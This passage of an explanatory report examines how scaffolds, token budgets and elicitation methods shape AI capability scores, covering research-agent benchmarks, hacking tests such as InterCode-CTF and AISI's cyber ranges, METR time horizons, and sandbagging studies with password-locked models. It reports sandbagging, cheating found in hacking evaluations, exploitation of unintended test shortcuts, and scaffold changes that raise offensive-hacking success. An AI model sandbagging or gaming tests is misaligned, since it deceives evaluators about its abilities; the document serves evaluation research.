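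The first scaffold, BasicAgent, let models use tools until they decided to stop or 12 hours had passed. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, after declaring that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers then wrote IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and told models to work in small steps.

| Model | BasicAgent (%) | IterativeAgent (%) | Change (points) |
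|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 | −4.9 |

Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with BasicAgent but trailed it by 8.3 with IterativeAgent. The standard errors were all below one point, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the scaffold depends on the model:

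interaction = o1's change − Claude's change = 11.2 − (−4.9) = 16.1 points

With an interaction this large, the choice of a common scaffold can determine which model ranks first. If IterativeAgent had helped both models equally, the interaction would have been zero, and BasicAgent would have understated both models' performance without changing their order. Haiku's and Gemini's scores also moved in opposite directions on GAIA, so the effect is not limited to research tasks.

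Starace and colleagues suspect that their prompts suited OpenAI's models. They think Claude might have stayed ahead if they had removed the option to stop and changed nothing else, but they didn't test this. They also caution that their scores are not an upper limit on what the models can do.

The comparison with people also depends on the scaffold. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The researchers used IterativeAgent for o1's long runs. With BasicAgent, the human lead would probably have looked much larger, and o1's abilities would have seemed less worrying.

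### Newer comparisons with shared parts

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 in six research scaffolds on 18 tasks. Each agent started with working code and had 100 attempts to improve it. All six used the same code editor and ran experiments the same way, so any differences in their results had to come from how they chose and remembered ideas.

The simplest scaffold, Autoresearch, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. Its average gain was 0.192 of the range between the worst and best possible scores, almost the same as the 0.193 gained by The AI Scientist v2, a much more elaborate tree search. AIDE finished in the middle and the MCTS version of AIRA came last, although AIRA had beaten AIDE in Meta's tests. Possible reasons for the different result include the different model, the shared editor and the fact that agents began with working code.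 The best scaffold on one benchmark may therefore be a poor default for another.

Autoresearch did best on tasks where many small changes helped, while broader searches did better where improvements were rare. Zou and colleagues used this pattern to build a seventh agent, which starts with a greedy search and explores more widely when it stops improving. It beat the other six, but the team designed it after studying results from this benchmark, so it needs testing on new tasks.

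They also found no significant link between the number of different solutions an agent tried and its final score. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Meta study, which looked at first ideas written from scratch. But agents that moved further from the supplied code tended to score higher. Staying close to a baseline may hold agents back, but the causation could also run the other way, because an agent that keeps finding improvements will move further from its starting point.

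In other recent tests, models have worked in general coding tools. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents up to 24 hours on each of six machine learning tasks. Three models shared one scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code. In that scaffold, GLM 5.2, which Anthropic did not make, ranked slightly higher on average than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 ranked slightly higher in Codex, OpenAI's general coding tool, than in MLEvolve, a specialised research scaffold. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once per condition, so these small differences may be chance.

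The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 runs, eight of them on the same task. To see how original the agents' methods were, Yang and colleagues broke 327 human entries and all the agents' methods into modules, such as the type of network or the way a method combines predictions. They counted how many modules differed between each agent's method and the closest human one. Nearly half of the agents' methods matched a human method in every module, and over 70% differed in at most one.

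The study also reports that 96.8% of the agents' methods fell within the range of human designs. A new choice within an existing module still counts as inside that range, so the figure allows for some originality. The study doesn't measure how far a typical new human method is from earlier ones. The agents used four scaffolds, so their closeness to human work probably comes at least partly from what the models learned in training.

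### When models write the scaffold

If no scaffold suits every model, each model could write its own. Researchers have been automating scaffold writing for several years. According to *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), an early system, Automated Design of Agentic Systems, had a model write new agents using an archive of earlier ones. A later system, Meta-Harness, also gives the model the earlier agents' code, scores and records of their work. *HarnessFlow* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which earlier scaffold to modify next.

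*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write scaffolds for other models. Each designer model had 12 or 24 hours to write a scaffold for another model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and could test it on practice tasks but not on the final ones. The average score beat the human-built baseline in only 5 of 39 combinations of designer and task type, and two of those five leads were about one point or less. The clearest success was Claude Opus 4.7's scaffold for command-line tasks, which scored 39.3%, compared with 32.6% for the best human-built one.

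Results also varied widely between attempts. The three scaffolds GPT-5.4 wrote for repairing software scored 50%, 17% and 7%. Some designers committed early to a weak design and spent their time fixing its details, as a researcher might with a poor baseline. The strongest designer here was Opus 4.7, so newer models may do better.

The best designs were similar to one another. For reasoning questions, they asked the model several times and took the most common answer. For coding and command-line tasks, they used short ReAct-style loops with a few tools. None of the best reasoning scaffolds used tree search or divided the work between a planner and workers.

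This convergence could mean that simple scaffolds work best within a limited budget. The near-tie between Autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2 fits that explanation. But the designers' training data probably included a lot about ReAct and majority voting, so they may have reproduced familiar designs without testing many others.

Other studies suggest that automated design often reduces variety unless researchers deliberately prevent it. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that showing a designer the best earlier agents improved performance but made new agents more alike. Its measure of similarity exaggerates this effect because it treats agents as similar when they solve the same tasks, as good agents often do. *ABSTRAL* (2026) reports that models often describe the same structure in different words, so it requires each new design to differ from earlier ones in both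 how its agents connect and what they do.

*EvoMAS* (2026) started with human designs that used 7 to 19 cooperating agents. After a few rounds of automatic changes, most designs had converged on 3 to 5 agents, but the agents communicated in patterns that none of the original designs had used.

Variety among scaffolds could be valuable if they solve different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five human-made scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software issues. The best solved 147, but together they solved 184. Some of that gain would have come from having five attempts at each issue. GPT-4o's medal rate in AIDE also rose, from 8.7% to 17.0%, when Chan and colleagues gave it six attempts at each contest. Running the best scaffold five times would have shown how much the different designs added.

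*Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) tries to produce scaffolds with different strengths by developing groups of them on different practice tasks. It also warns that recent studies often develop and test scaffolds on overlapping tasks, which can make a scaffold look better than it is. A fair test would give two automated designers the same budget, rewarding one only for its best score and the other also for trying different structures. Running both sets of scaffolds equally often on new tasks would then show whether the more varied set solved problems that repeated attempts with one design could not.

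## Hacking tests whose results changed with the scaffold and the budget

AI companies and governments test whether models can hack, because a model that could break into computer systems on its own would make serious attacks much easier. In 2024, two teams showed that published scores were far lower than existing models could achieve.

### Flags and simulated networks

Many of these tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, borrowed from competitions for human hackers. The organisers hide a short piece of text, called the flag, in a deliberately flawed program, file or website. Anyone who submits the right flag has solved the task, so a computer can grade it. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students.

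CTF tasks are short and always contain a flaw to find. Attacking a simulated network, known as a cyber range, is closer to a real attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on ranges whose weaknesses form a chain, so an agent has to complete many steps in order. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have lacked some of the defences found in real networks, such as staff who respond to an intruder.

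Small differences in an agent's reliability at each step become large differences over a long chain of steps. If an agent completes each of n steps with probability p, independently of the others, it finishes the chain with probability pⁿ. With 32 steps, an agent that is 95% reliable at each step finishes 19% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 72% of the time. A modest improvement in a scaffold could therefore look like a large gain in ability. Real agents can retry a failed step, which makes the effect smaller.

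### The revision of InterCode-CTF

In the first published results, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks. Google DeepMind then reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81, just under 30%. In September 2024, EnIGMA, a scaffold built around interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. Three months later, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that a much simpler design solved 81 of 85, or 95%. The paper came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

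Turtayev and colleagues started from the benchmark's own agent, which had ten turns per task and saw only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each result. They gave the agent its full history and longer outputs, installed software that the model had tried to use, and made it reply in a fixed format so that its commands would run. In the final version, GPT-4o worked in a ReAct loop for up to 30 turns, and o1-preview, a newer model, wrote a plan partway through. The agent had five attempts at each task, starting over each time.

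Their results allow a rough breakdown of the improvement:

| Set-up | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Original agent, GPT-4o | 10 | 43 |
| New scaffold, GPT-4o writes the plan too | 5 | 79 |
| New scaffold, o1-preview writes the plan | 5 | 81 |

Extra attempts raised the number of solved tasks by 17. The new scaffold then added 36 more, even with half as many attempts, and the newer planning model added only two. This breakdown depends on the order of the changes, since extra attempts might have added more or fewer solved tasks in the new scaffold.

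Newer models did not always score higher in the original agent. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks, while the older GPT-4 solved 40 and o1-preview solved 49. A tester who used only that agent would have concluded that GPT-4o was worse at hacking than GPT-4.

The limited benefit of extra attempts also suggests that the scaffold held back the results. If GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving each task, ten independent attempts would have solved about 97% of them. Ten attempts solved only 51%, so GPT-4o must have had almost no chance of solving many of the tasks in that set-up. Trying again does not help if the scaffold keeps cutting off the part of a file that contains the answer.

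Turtayev and colleagues also changed the final set-up one part at a time:

| Change to the final set-up | Tasks lost (of 81) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in the ReAct loop | 10 |
| Original command format | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 4 |
| No planning step | 3 |
| No extra software | 3 |
| 10 seconds per command instead of 5 minutes | 3 |

A loss of three tasks could easily be luck, but the loss of eight, which came from changing only the format in which the model gave its commands, is more convincing. The losses from the five scaffold changes in the table add up to 21 tasks, fewer than the 36 that separated the old and new scaffolds. Some of the other 15 may come from the ReAct loop and the fuller history, which the researchers did not remove. The parts may also compensate for each other, so that removing any one of them loses few tasks.

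A more elaborate search, which tried five actions at each step and continued from the best two, did no better than ReAct with a plan. The earlier scores were low because of basic faults in the set-up, and fixing them required no new theory of agent design.

### How far to trust the 95%

Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 tasks used to test EnIGMA, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its score on the remaining 85 was 85%, and if it solved them all, its score was 67%. The improvement over EnIGMA on the same tasks was therefore between 11 and 28 percentage points, not necessarily the 23-point difference between the headline figures.

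The comparison with DeepMind is harder to interpret, because Turtayev and colleagues did not run Gemini 1.0. Its score might have been low because of the scaffold, the model or both.

Some of the answers may also have been in GPT's training data. When the researchers asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which suggested to the researchers that the tasks were easy. Excluding all nine would still give a score of about 95%. However, this check would not detect a model that remembered a published method but not the flag.

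Turtayev and colleagues also improved their agent over several weeks on the same tasks they used for the final score, for example by installing software the agent had asked for on those tasks. The 95% score shows how well the models could do on these 85 problems, but the agent would probably do somewhat worse on new ones of the same difficulty.

InterCode-CTF is still used to test weaker models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) ran it with small language models in a different agent framework, Pydantic AI. Comparing those results with older ones would again mix the effects of the model and the scaffold.

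### Project Naptime

Six months earlier, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, had found a similar problem with Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The benchmark gave a model the source code of a small flawed program and asked for an input that would trigger the flaw. The model had to answer without any reasoning and could not run the program. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence.

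Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought that the earlier test setup made the model work in a way no human expert would. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and inspect the program with a debugger. It also checked each proposed answer automatically. Each attempt could last 16 steps, and with up to 20 attempts, the best score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one set of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another.

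The GPT-4 Turbo results show where the improvement came from. "Direct answer" means Meta's prompt, and the memory tests here include a better crash detector that Glazunov and Brand added to the benchmark.

| Tests | Direct answer, 1 attempt | Direct answer, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
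| The same, without an easy shortcut | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, almost all the improvement came from the scaffold. On the memory tests, the crash detector alone raised the one-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32, because it detected successes that the original grader had missed. Naptime then added little on the first attempt but made further attempts much more useful. Allowing twenty attempts instead of one raised the direct-answer score by 0.10 and the Naptime score by 0.40.

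Glazunov and Brand also noticed that many of the memory tests had an easy, unintended solution. After they removed it, the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.58. The lower score is more useful because a stronger scaffold can make a model better at exploiting faults in a test as well as at the intended task.

Weaker models benefited less from Naptime. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on the buffer overflow tests after 20 direct answers and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suggest that small models struggle to combine several tools reliably. But the prompt was partly to blame, because it did not mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding a sentence to explain this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72.

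Scores also depended on how the evaluators divided the budget between attempts and steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 on the original memory tests with 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. Doubling the number of attempts raised the score to 0.68, while doubling the step limit raised it to 0.76. Both changes doubled the maximum total number of steps, but longer attempts helped more in this one comparison.

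### A cap on steps is part of the baseline

A limit on steps, tokens, time or money keeps a test affordable, and researchers who reuse a harness may inherit its limit. InterCode-CTF originally limited agents to ten turns. Turtayev and colleagues found that agents often discovered the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it, so the harness recorded these runs as failures to hack.

The cap is therefore part of the baseline, even when nobody thinks of it as a design choice. If b is the budget, the measured score is the share of runs that would succeed within b. The elicitation gap defined earlier can include the budget as well as the scaffold:

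gap(m, s, b) = max over s′ and b′ of score(m, s′, b′) − score(m, s, b)

The cap also affects which scaffolds look good. Spending one turn on a plan uses a tenth of a 10-turn budget but a thirtieth of a 30-turn budget. An evaluator who compares scaffolds under a tight cap may reject the one that would do best with more turns.

A larger budget does not always help. In the arcade games, the sample MCTS agent barely improved with 30 times as many simulations, because it still searched only ten moves ahead. Until late 2025, evaluators saw a similar limit in hacking tests, where most models soon lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from a mistake.

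In early 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that this had changed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment in which each organisation ran some of its private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also used compaction (automatic summaries of older parts of a run), and Irregular did something similar.

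Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, but more for the newer ones. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as hacking tests typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks within 50 million tokens but not within 10 million.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + c × log₂(b)

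Here a and c are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at around 650 million tokens. The pattern must eventually stop, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

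The average run cost AISI about $10, and none cost more than $60. If costs grew in proportion to tokens, the most expensive runs at 650 million tokens would cost a little under $800. A criminal with one valuable target could easily afford that, but an evaluator might need to pay it for hundreds of tasks, several times each. Attackers may therefore be able to spend more on each target than evaluators can on each task.

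Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to fall as a larger cap lets more runs finish, then rise as the extra money goes to hopeless ones. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts under each of three caps:

| Cap per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $20 | 1 | $20 |
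| $5 | $80 | 8 | $10 |
| $50 | $400 | 12 | $33 |

The $5 cap is the most economical, but it misses a third of the successes found with the $50 cap. AISI recommends looking for the low point in this curve to avoid overspending. That works for estimating what an attack would usually cost, but less well for finding out what a model can do at all, since some attackers would pay $33.

The experiment could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The extra tokens might have been of little use without compaction, for example. But AISI found that models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a larger budget, so the model matters too. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

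A fixed cap can also distort estimates of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one-twentieth of the budget in the experiment with Irregular. If newer models make better use of large budgets, a low cap will understate their ability more than that of older models, and progress will look slower than it is. In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising the caps changed how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

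### Open contests and cheap upgrades

Evaluators can ask other people to find better scaffolds. AISI offered a bounty for new ones in November 2024. In 2025, Artem Petrov and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research tried open contests, which they describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. They added AI tracks to two CTF competitions for people, one with about 400 teams and the other with about 8,000, and offered $7,500 in prizes. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of the smaller event and the top 10% of the larger one.

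This approach tests designs that one laboratory might never try, and it compares agents with humans on new tasks. Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents could reliably solve challenges that took a typical human participant up to an hour. But the best result from many teams includes some luck, and a contest alone does not show whether the winning agent had a better scaffold, a better model or a larger budget.

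Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* compares several scaffolds, and its main figures are "best-harness success rates", the results from whichever scaffold did best. This reduces the risk of blaming a model for a poor scaffold, although picking the highest of several noisy scores will overstate performance slightly.

Attackers can continue this work after a model's release. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Boyi Wei and colleagues studied how much an agent could improve on InterCode-CTF with only eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. They considered changes such as repeated attempts, longer runs, better prompts and further training on the agent's own successes. Without help from a stronger model, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40% relative to its starting level, so an agent that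 began at 30%, for example, would end above 42%.

A test before release therefore measures only what a model can do with the scaffolds available at the time. If someone later finds a better scaffold, the developer can't withdraw a model whose weights are public. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI's comparisons of open and closed models may slightly understate the open models' abilities because AISI did not tune its set-up for them.

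### Network tests and success in every run

AISI's simulated network The Last Ones takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also plotted how far each model got as its token budget increased, up to 100 million tokens. Counting steps makes a failure more informative, but it does not show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan, which a better scaffold might fix.

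AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the resources that a typical successful run used:

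| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

These perfect scores depended on a long time limit. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have solved the network in at most 5 of 11 runs, because its median time was 42.6 hours. It would have looked unreliable, and the two models would have seemed to differ in ability when they differed mostly in speed.

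Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The difference between Sol's results and those of the Astra models is too large to be chance, but it does not prove that Sol lacked the ability.

The successes are more informative, but only about the conditions tested. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. No security team was watching, so the result does not show that the models could avoid detection. Evaluators also need to check that successes are genuine, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations.

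Once a model succeeds in every run, no scaffold can raise its score on that test, so the measured elicitation gap is zero. But 12 successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. A scaffold that raised the rate from 85% to 99% would probably go unnoticed in a test of this size. Scaffolds could also change the time and cost of an attack, which affect how many people could afford one and how many targets they could try.

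Scaffolds can make more difference on harder tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and solved none of the most difficult group. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points when it could keep its reasoning between moves, so a model that succeeds in every run of one test can still depend heavily on its scaffold in another.

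AISI plans to split the next version of Zero Energy into two tests, one starting outside the network and the other from a foothold inside it. If the Astra models start failing when they have to break in from outside, AISI will again need to test whether a better scaffold or a larger budget would have let them succeed.

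## How evaluators choose scaffolds and what their results can rule out

An evaluator whose model fails a test can nearly always try another scaffold, so every published score depends partly on when the evaluator stopped trying new ones. Some evaluators use the same scaffold for every model, while others spend weeks improving a scaffold for the model they are testing.

### METR's scaffolds and time horizons

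METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 software and research tasks and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted this curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. The constant β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For OpenAI's o1, it was 39 minutes.

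Moderate improvements in a scaffold can greatly change a model's measured 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. If success declines with task length at that rate, a model would have about a 35% chance on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and a scaffold that raised this to 50% would double the measured horizon.

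Most models ran in Modular, a simple scaffold much like ReAct. o1 ran in Triframe, which makes the model write a plan before each action and then propose six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average score. METR developed both scaffolds on separate practice tasks.

METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for each of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used the same scaffolds for the other models with minor changes at most. Kwa and colleagues call their results "a reasonable lower bound" and say that some models may be somewhat more capable than measured. The uneven effort also makes individual models harder to compare, because the scaffolds may have suited some of the other models less well.

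More spending might have helped, but only with a scaffold that could use it, for example by making several attempts and keeping the best, because most models stopped improving long before they reached their token limits. There was room to spend more, since over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would charge.

If a scaffold understates every model's time horizon by the same proportion, the measured doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. A scaffold that halved every horizon would make models seem to reach any given task length about seven months late.

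A growing elicitation gap is more misleading. Suppose a scaffold captures the full horizon of models at the start of a two-year period but only half at the end. If the true horizon doubles 3.5 times, the measured one doubles only 2.5 times, so a doubling time of 207 days would be measured as 289 days.

### Claude Code and Codex compared with METR's scaffolds

Sceptics asked whether the scaffolds that AI companies sell to programmers would produce longer time horizons than METR's own. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this with two models. METR compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the results and counting how often each scaffold came out ahead.

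| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | Samples in which the company's scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The result for Opus was close to a coin toss, and the result for GPT-5 leaned towards METR's scaffold.

METR checked several ways the test could have been unfair. It read transcripts of tasks where the companies' scaffolds did much worse and found that the grader had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks. METR rescored those runs and then gave Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

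The companies designed these scaffolds mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, which may explain why the scaffolds did no better on tasks without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to respond. In one run in Claude Code, Opus identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, and submitted it anyway.

The test could have missed a moderate difference. A commenter writing for METR, in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, accepts that METR's confidence intervals are large and that it has too few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed the task length that METR could measure accurately. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's public data now covers 228 tasks. It finds that the time humans take is a good overall guide to how hard tasks are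 for AI, but with an irregularity among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

METR's preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. So the comparison was between each company's scaffold and the METR scaffold that seemed to suit the model better. METR can reasonably conclude that its better scaffold was about as good as the company's, but not that the choice of scaffold makes no difference. On CORE-Bench Hard, Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the scaffold written for that benchmark.

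### A rule for when to stop

In earlier guidelines, METR (2024) proposed a stopping rule based on why the model fails. Evaluators first improve the agent on practice tasks, sorting its failures into three types, and then run the final test.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun or continue the task, or count the run as a success |
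| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or try a fix on the practice tasks and leave what remains |

Evaluators may stop practising once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure, or once they have addressed the five main causes of failure if new ones keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests testing this declaration later by asking another team to try to improve it.

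This rule makes the decision to stop easier to review, because an outsider can read the transcripts and check how the evaluators classified each failure. However, METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not carried out a full evaluation with them. "Real" failures also include those that would take a lot of work on the scaffold to fix, so a score that meets the rule can still be too low.

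In the time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues examined 32 of o1's failed runs and found that in 16, the model gave up early or submitted an answer without checking it. Under METR's guidelines, an unchecked answer counts as spurious if the model has plenty of tokens left. Some of these runs might therefore have needed a fix and a rerun, even though o1 was one of the two models METR had worked on most.

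### Inspect and AISI's checklist

AISI publishes Inspect, the testing library whose default ReAct agent Starace used for GAIA. METR has moved from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect. It ran Claude Code and Codex through an existing Inspect add-on. In June 2026, AISI announced it was releasing more of the software behind its evaluations.

A shared library makes scaffolds easier to compare, because evaluators can change the agent and keep the same tasks and grader. It may also lead many evaluators to use the same default agent, with any faults it has. The comparison with Claude Code and Codex shows how evaluators can use the library without relying on its defaults.

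AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, summarises a checklist that covers scientific rigour, sharing knowledge within the institute and the craft of elicitation. In roughly the order an evaluator would need them, its main steps are:

1. Establish a suitable baseline, decide how to analyse the results and run a pilot study.
2. Prevent information about the final tasks from leaking into development, and allow for differences between the practice and final tasks.
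3. Find and fix glaring failures, and make sure the agent uses its tools properly.
4. Try all the prompting techniques that could help, such as asking the model to reason step by step.
5. Report the results in a consistent format, including changes that did not help.

Reporting unsuccessful changes saves colleagues from repeating them and helps readers judge a low score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by an AISI team, makes the related point that readers can't tell from a pass rate alone how much further engineering would help.

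Elicitation is not routine, even with the checklist. AISI calls it "part science, part craft", warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, and treats the more creative parts of its advice as still developing. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

### What people could do with a model and what it might do by itself

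Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most harm a person could do by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model itself might become in real use if some inputs bring out behaviour it did not show in testing. One reason a model might behave differently in testing is sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly on a test.

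A scaffold search mainly informs the human-bounding estimate. The engineers who try different scaffolds stand in for the people who might misuse the model, so the estimate depends on whether the engineers are at least as capable as those people. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform terrorists likely to be working alone. The same team could not stand in for everyone who might improve a model with public weights over several years.

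A scaffold search is weaker evidence about what a model might do by itself. A better scaffold can reveal an ability that a poor interface was hiding, which is useful to know no matter who might later use it. But a model could sandbag in every scaffold, and the evaluator might mistake its consistently low scores for a real limit.

One way Redwood suggests addressing this problem is to argue that sandbagging is unlikely, for example because the model cannot work out how to do it or because its scores follow the trend set by earlier models. Redwood judged that models at the time could barely reason about how to sandbag, but evaluators need to check this again for each new model.

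Evaluators can instead fine-tune the model on similar tasks, so that training penalises poor performance. This works only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the evaluators can recognise a better answer. Suppose they divide ten dangerous tasks equally between training and testing, and the only task that involves collusion between models is in the test set. A model that hides only its ability to collude would do its best on all five training tasks, so training would not correct its sandbagging.

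In an experiment called the Elicitation Game, researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They used circuit breaking to make some of these models harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that circuit breaking changes both a model's answers and its internal representations when the password is missing.

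The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting techniques worked on both kinds of model. On programming tasks, the circuit-broken models showed their ability only after further training, either ordinary fine-tuning or training not to refuse requests. The experiment did not test full agent scaffolds. Like prompts, scaffolds influence a model mainly through what it reads, so they might also have failed on the programming tasks.

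*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore a hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. When the researchers could judge answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. When fine-tuning unlocks a password-locked model, this shows that the method can work, but not that it will work on a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

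### What the EU's code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies can assess the most serious risks from general-purpose AI. Following it is optional, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information and recalls.

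Companies that sign the code agree to use elicitation techniques that are at least "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The techniques must minimise the risk of underestimating a model and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The code's examples include fine-tuning the model, improving prompts, and changing the scaffold, tools and computing budget.

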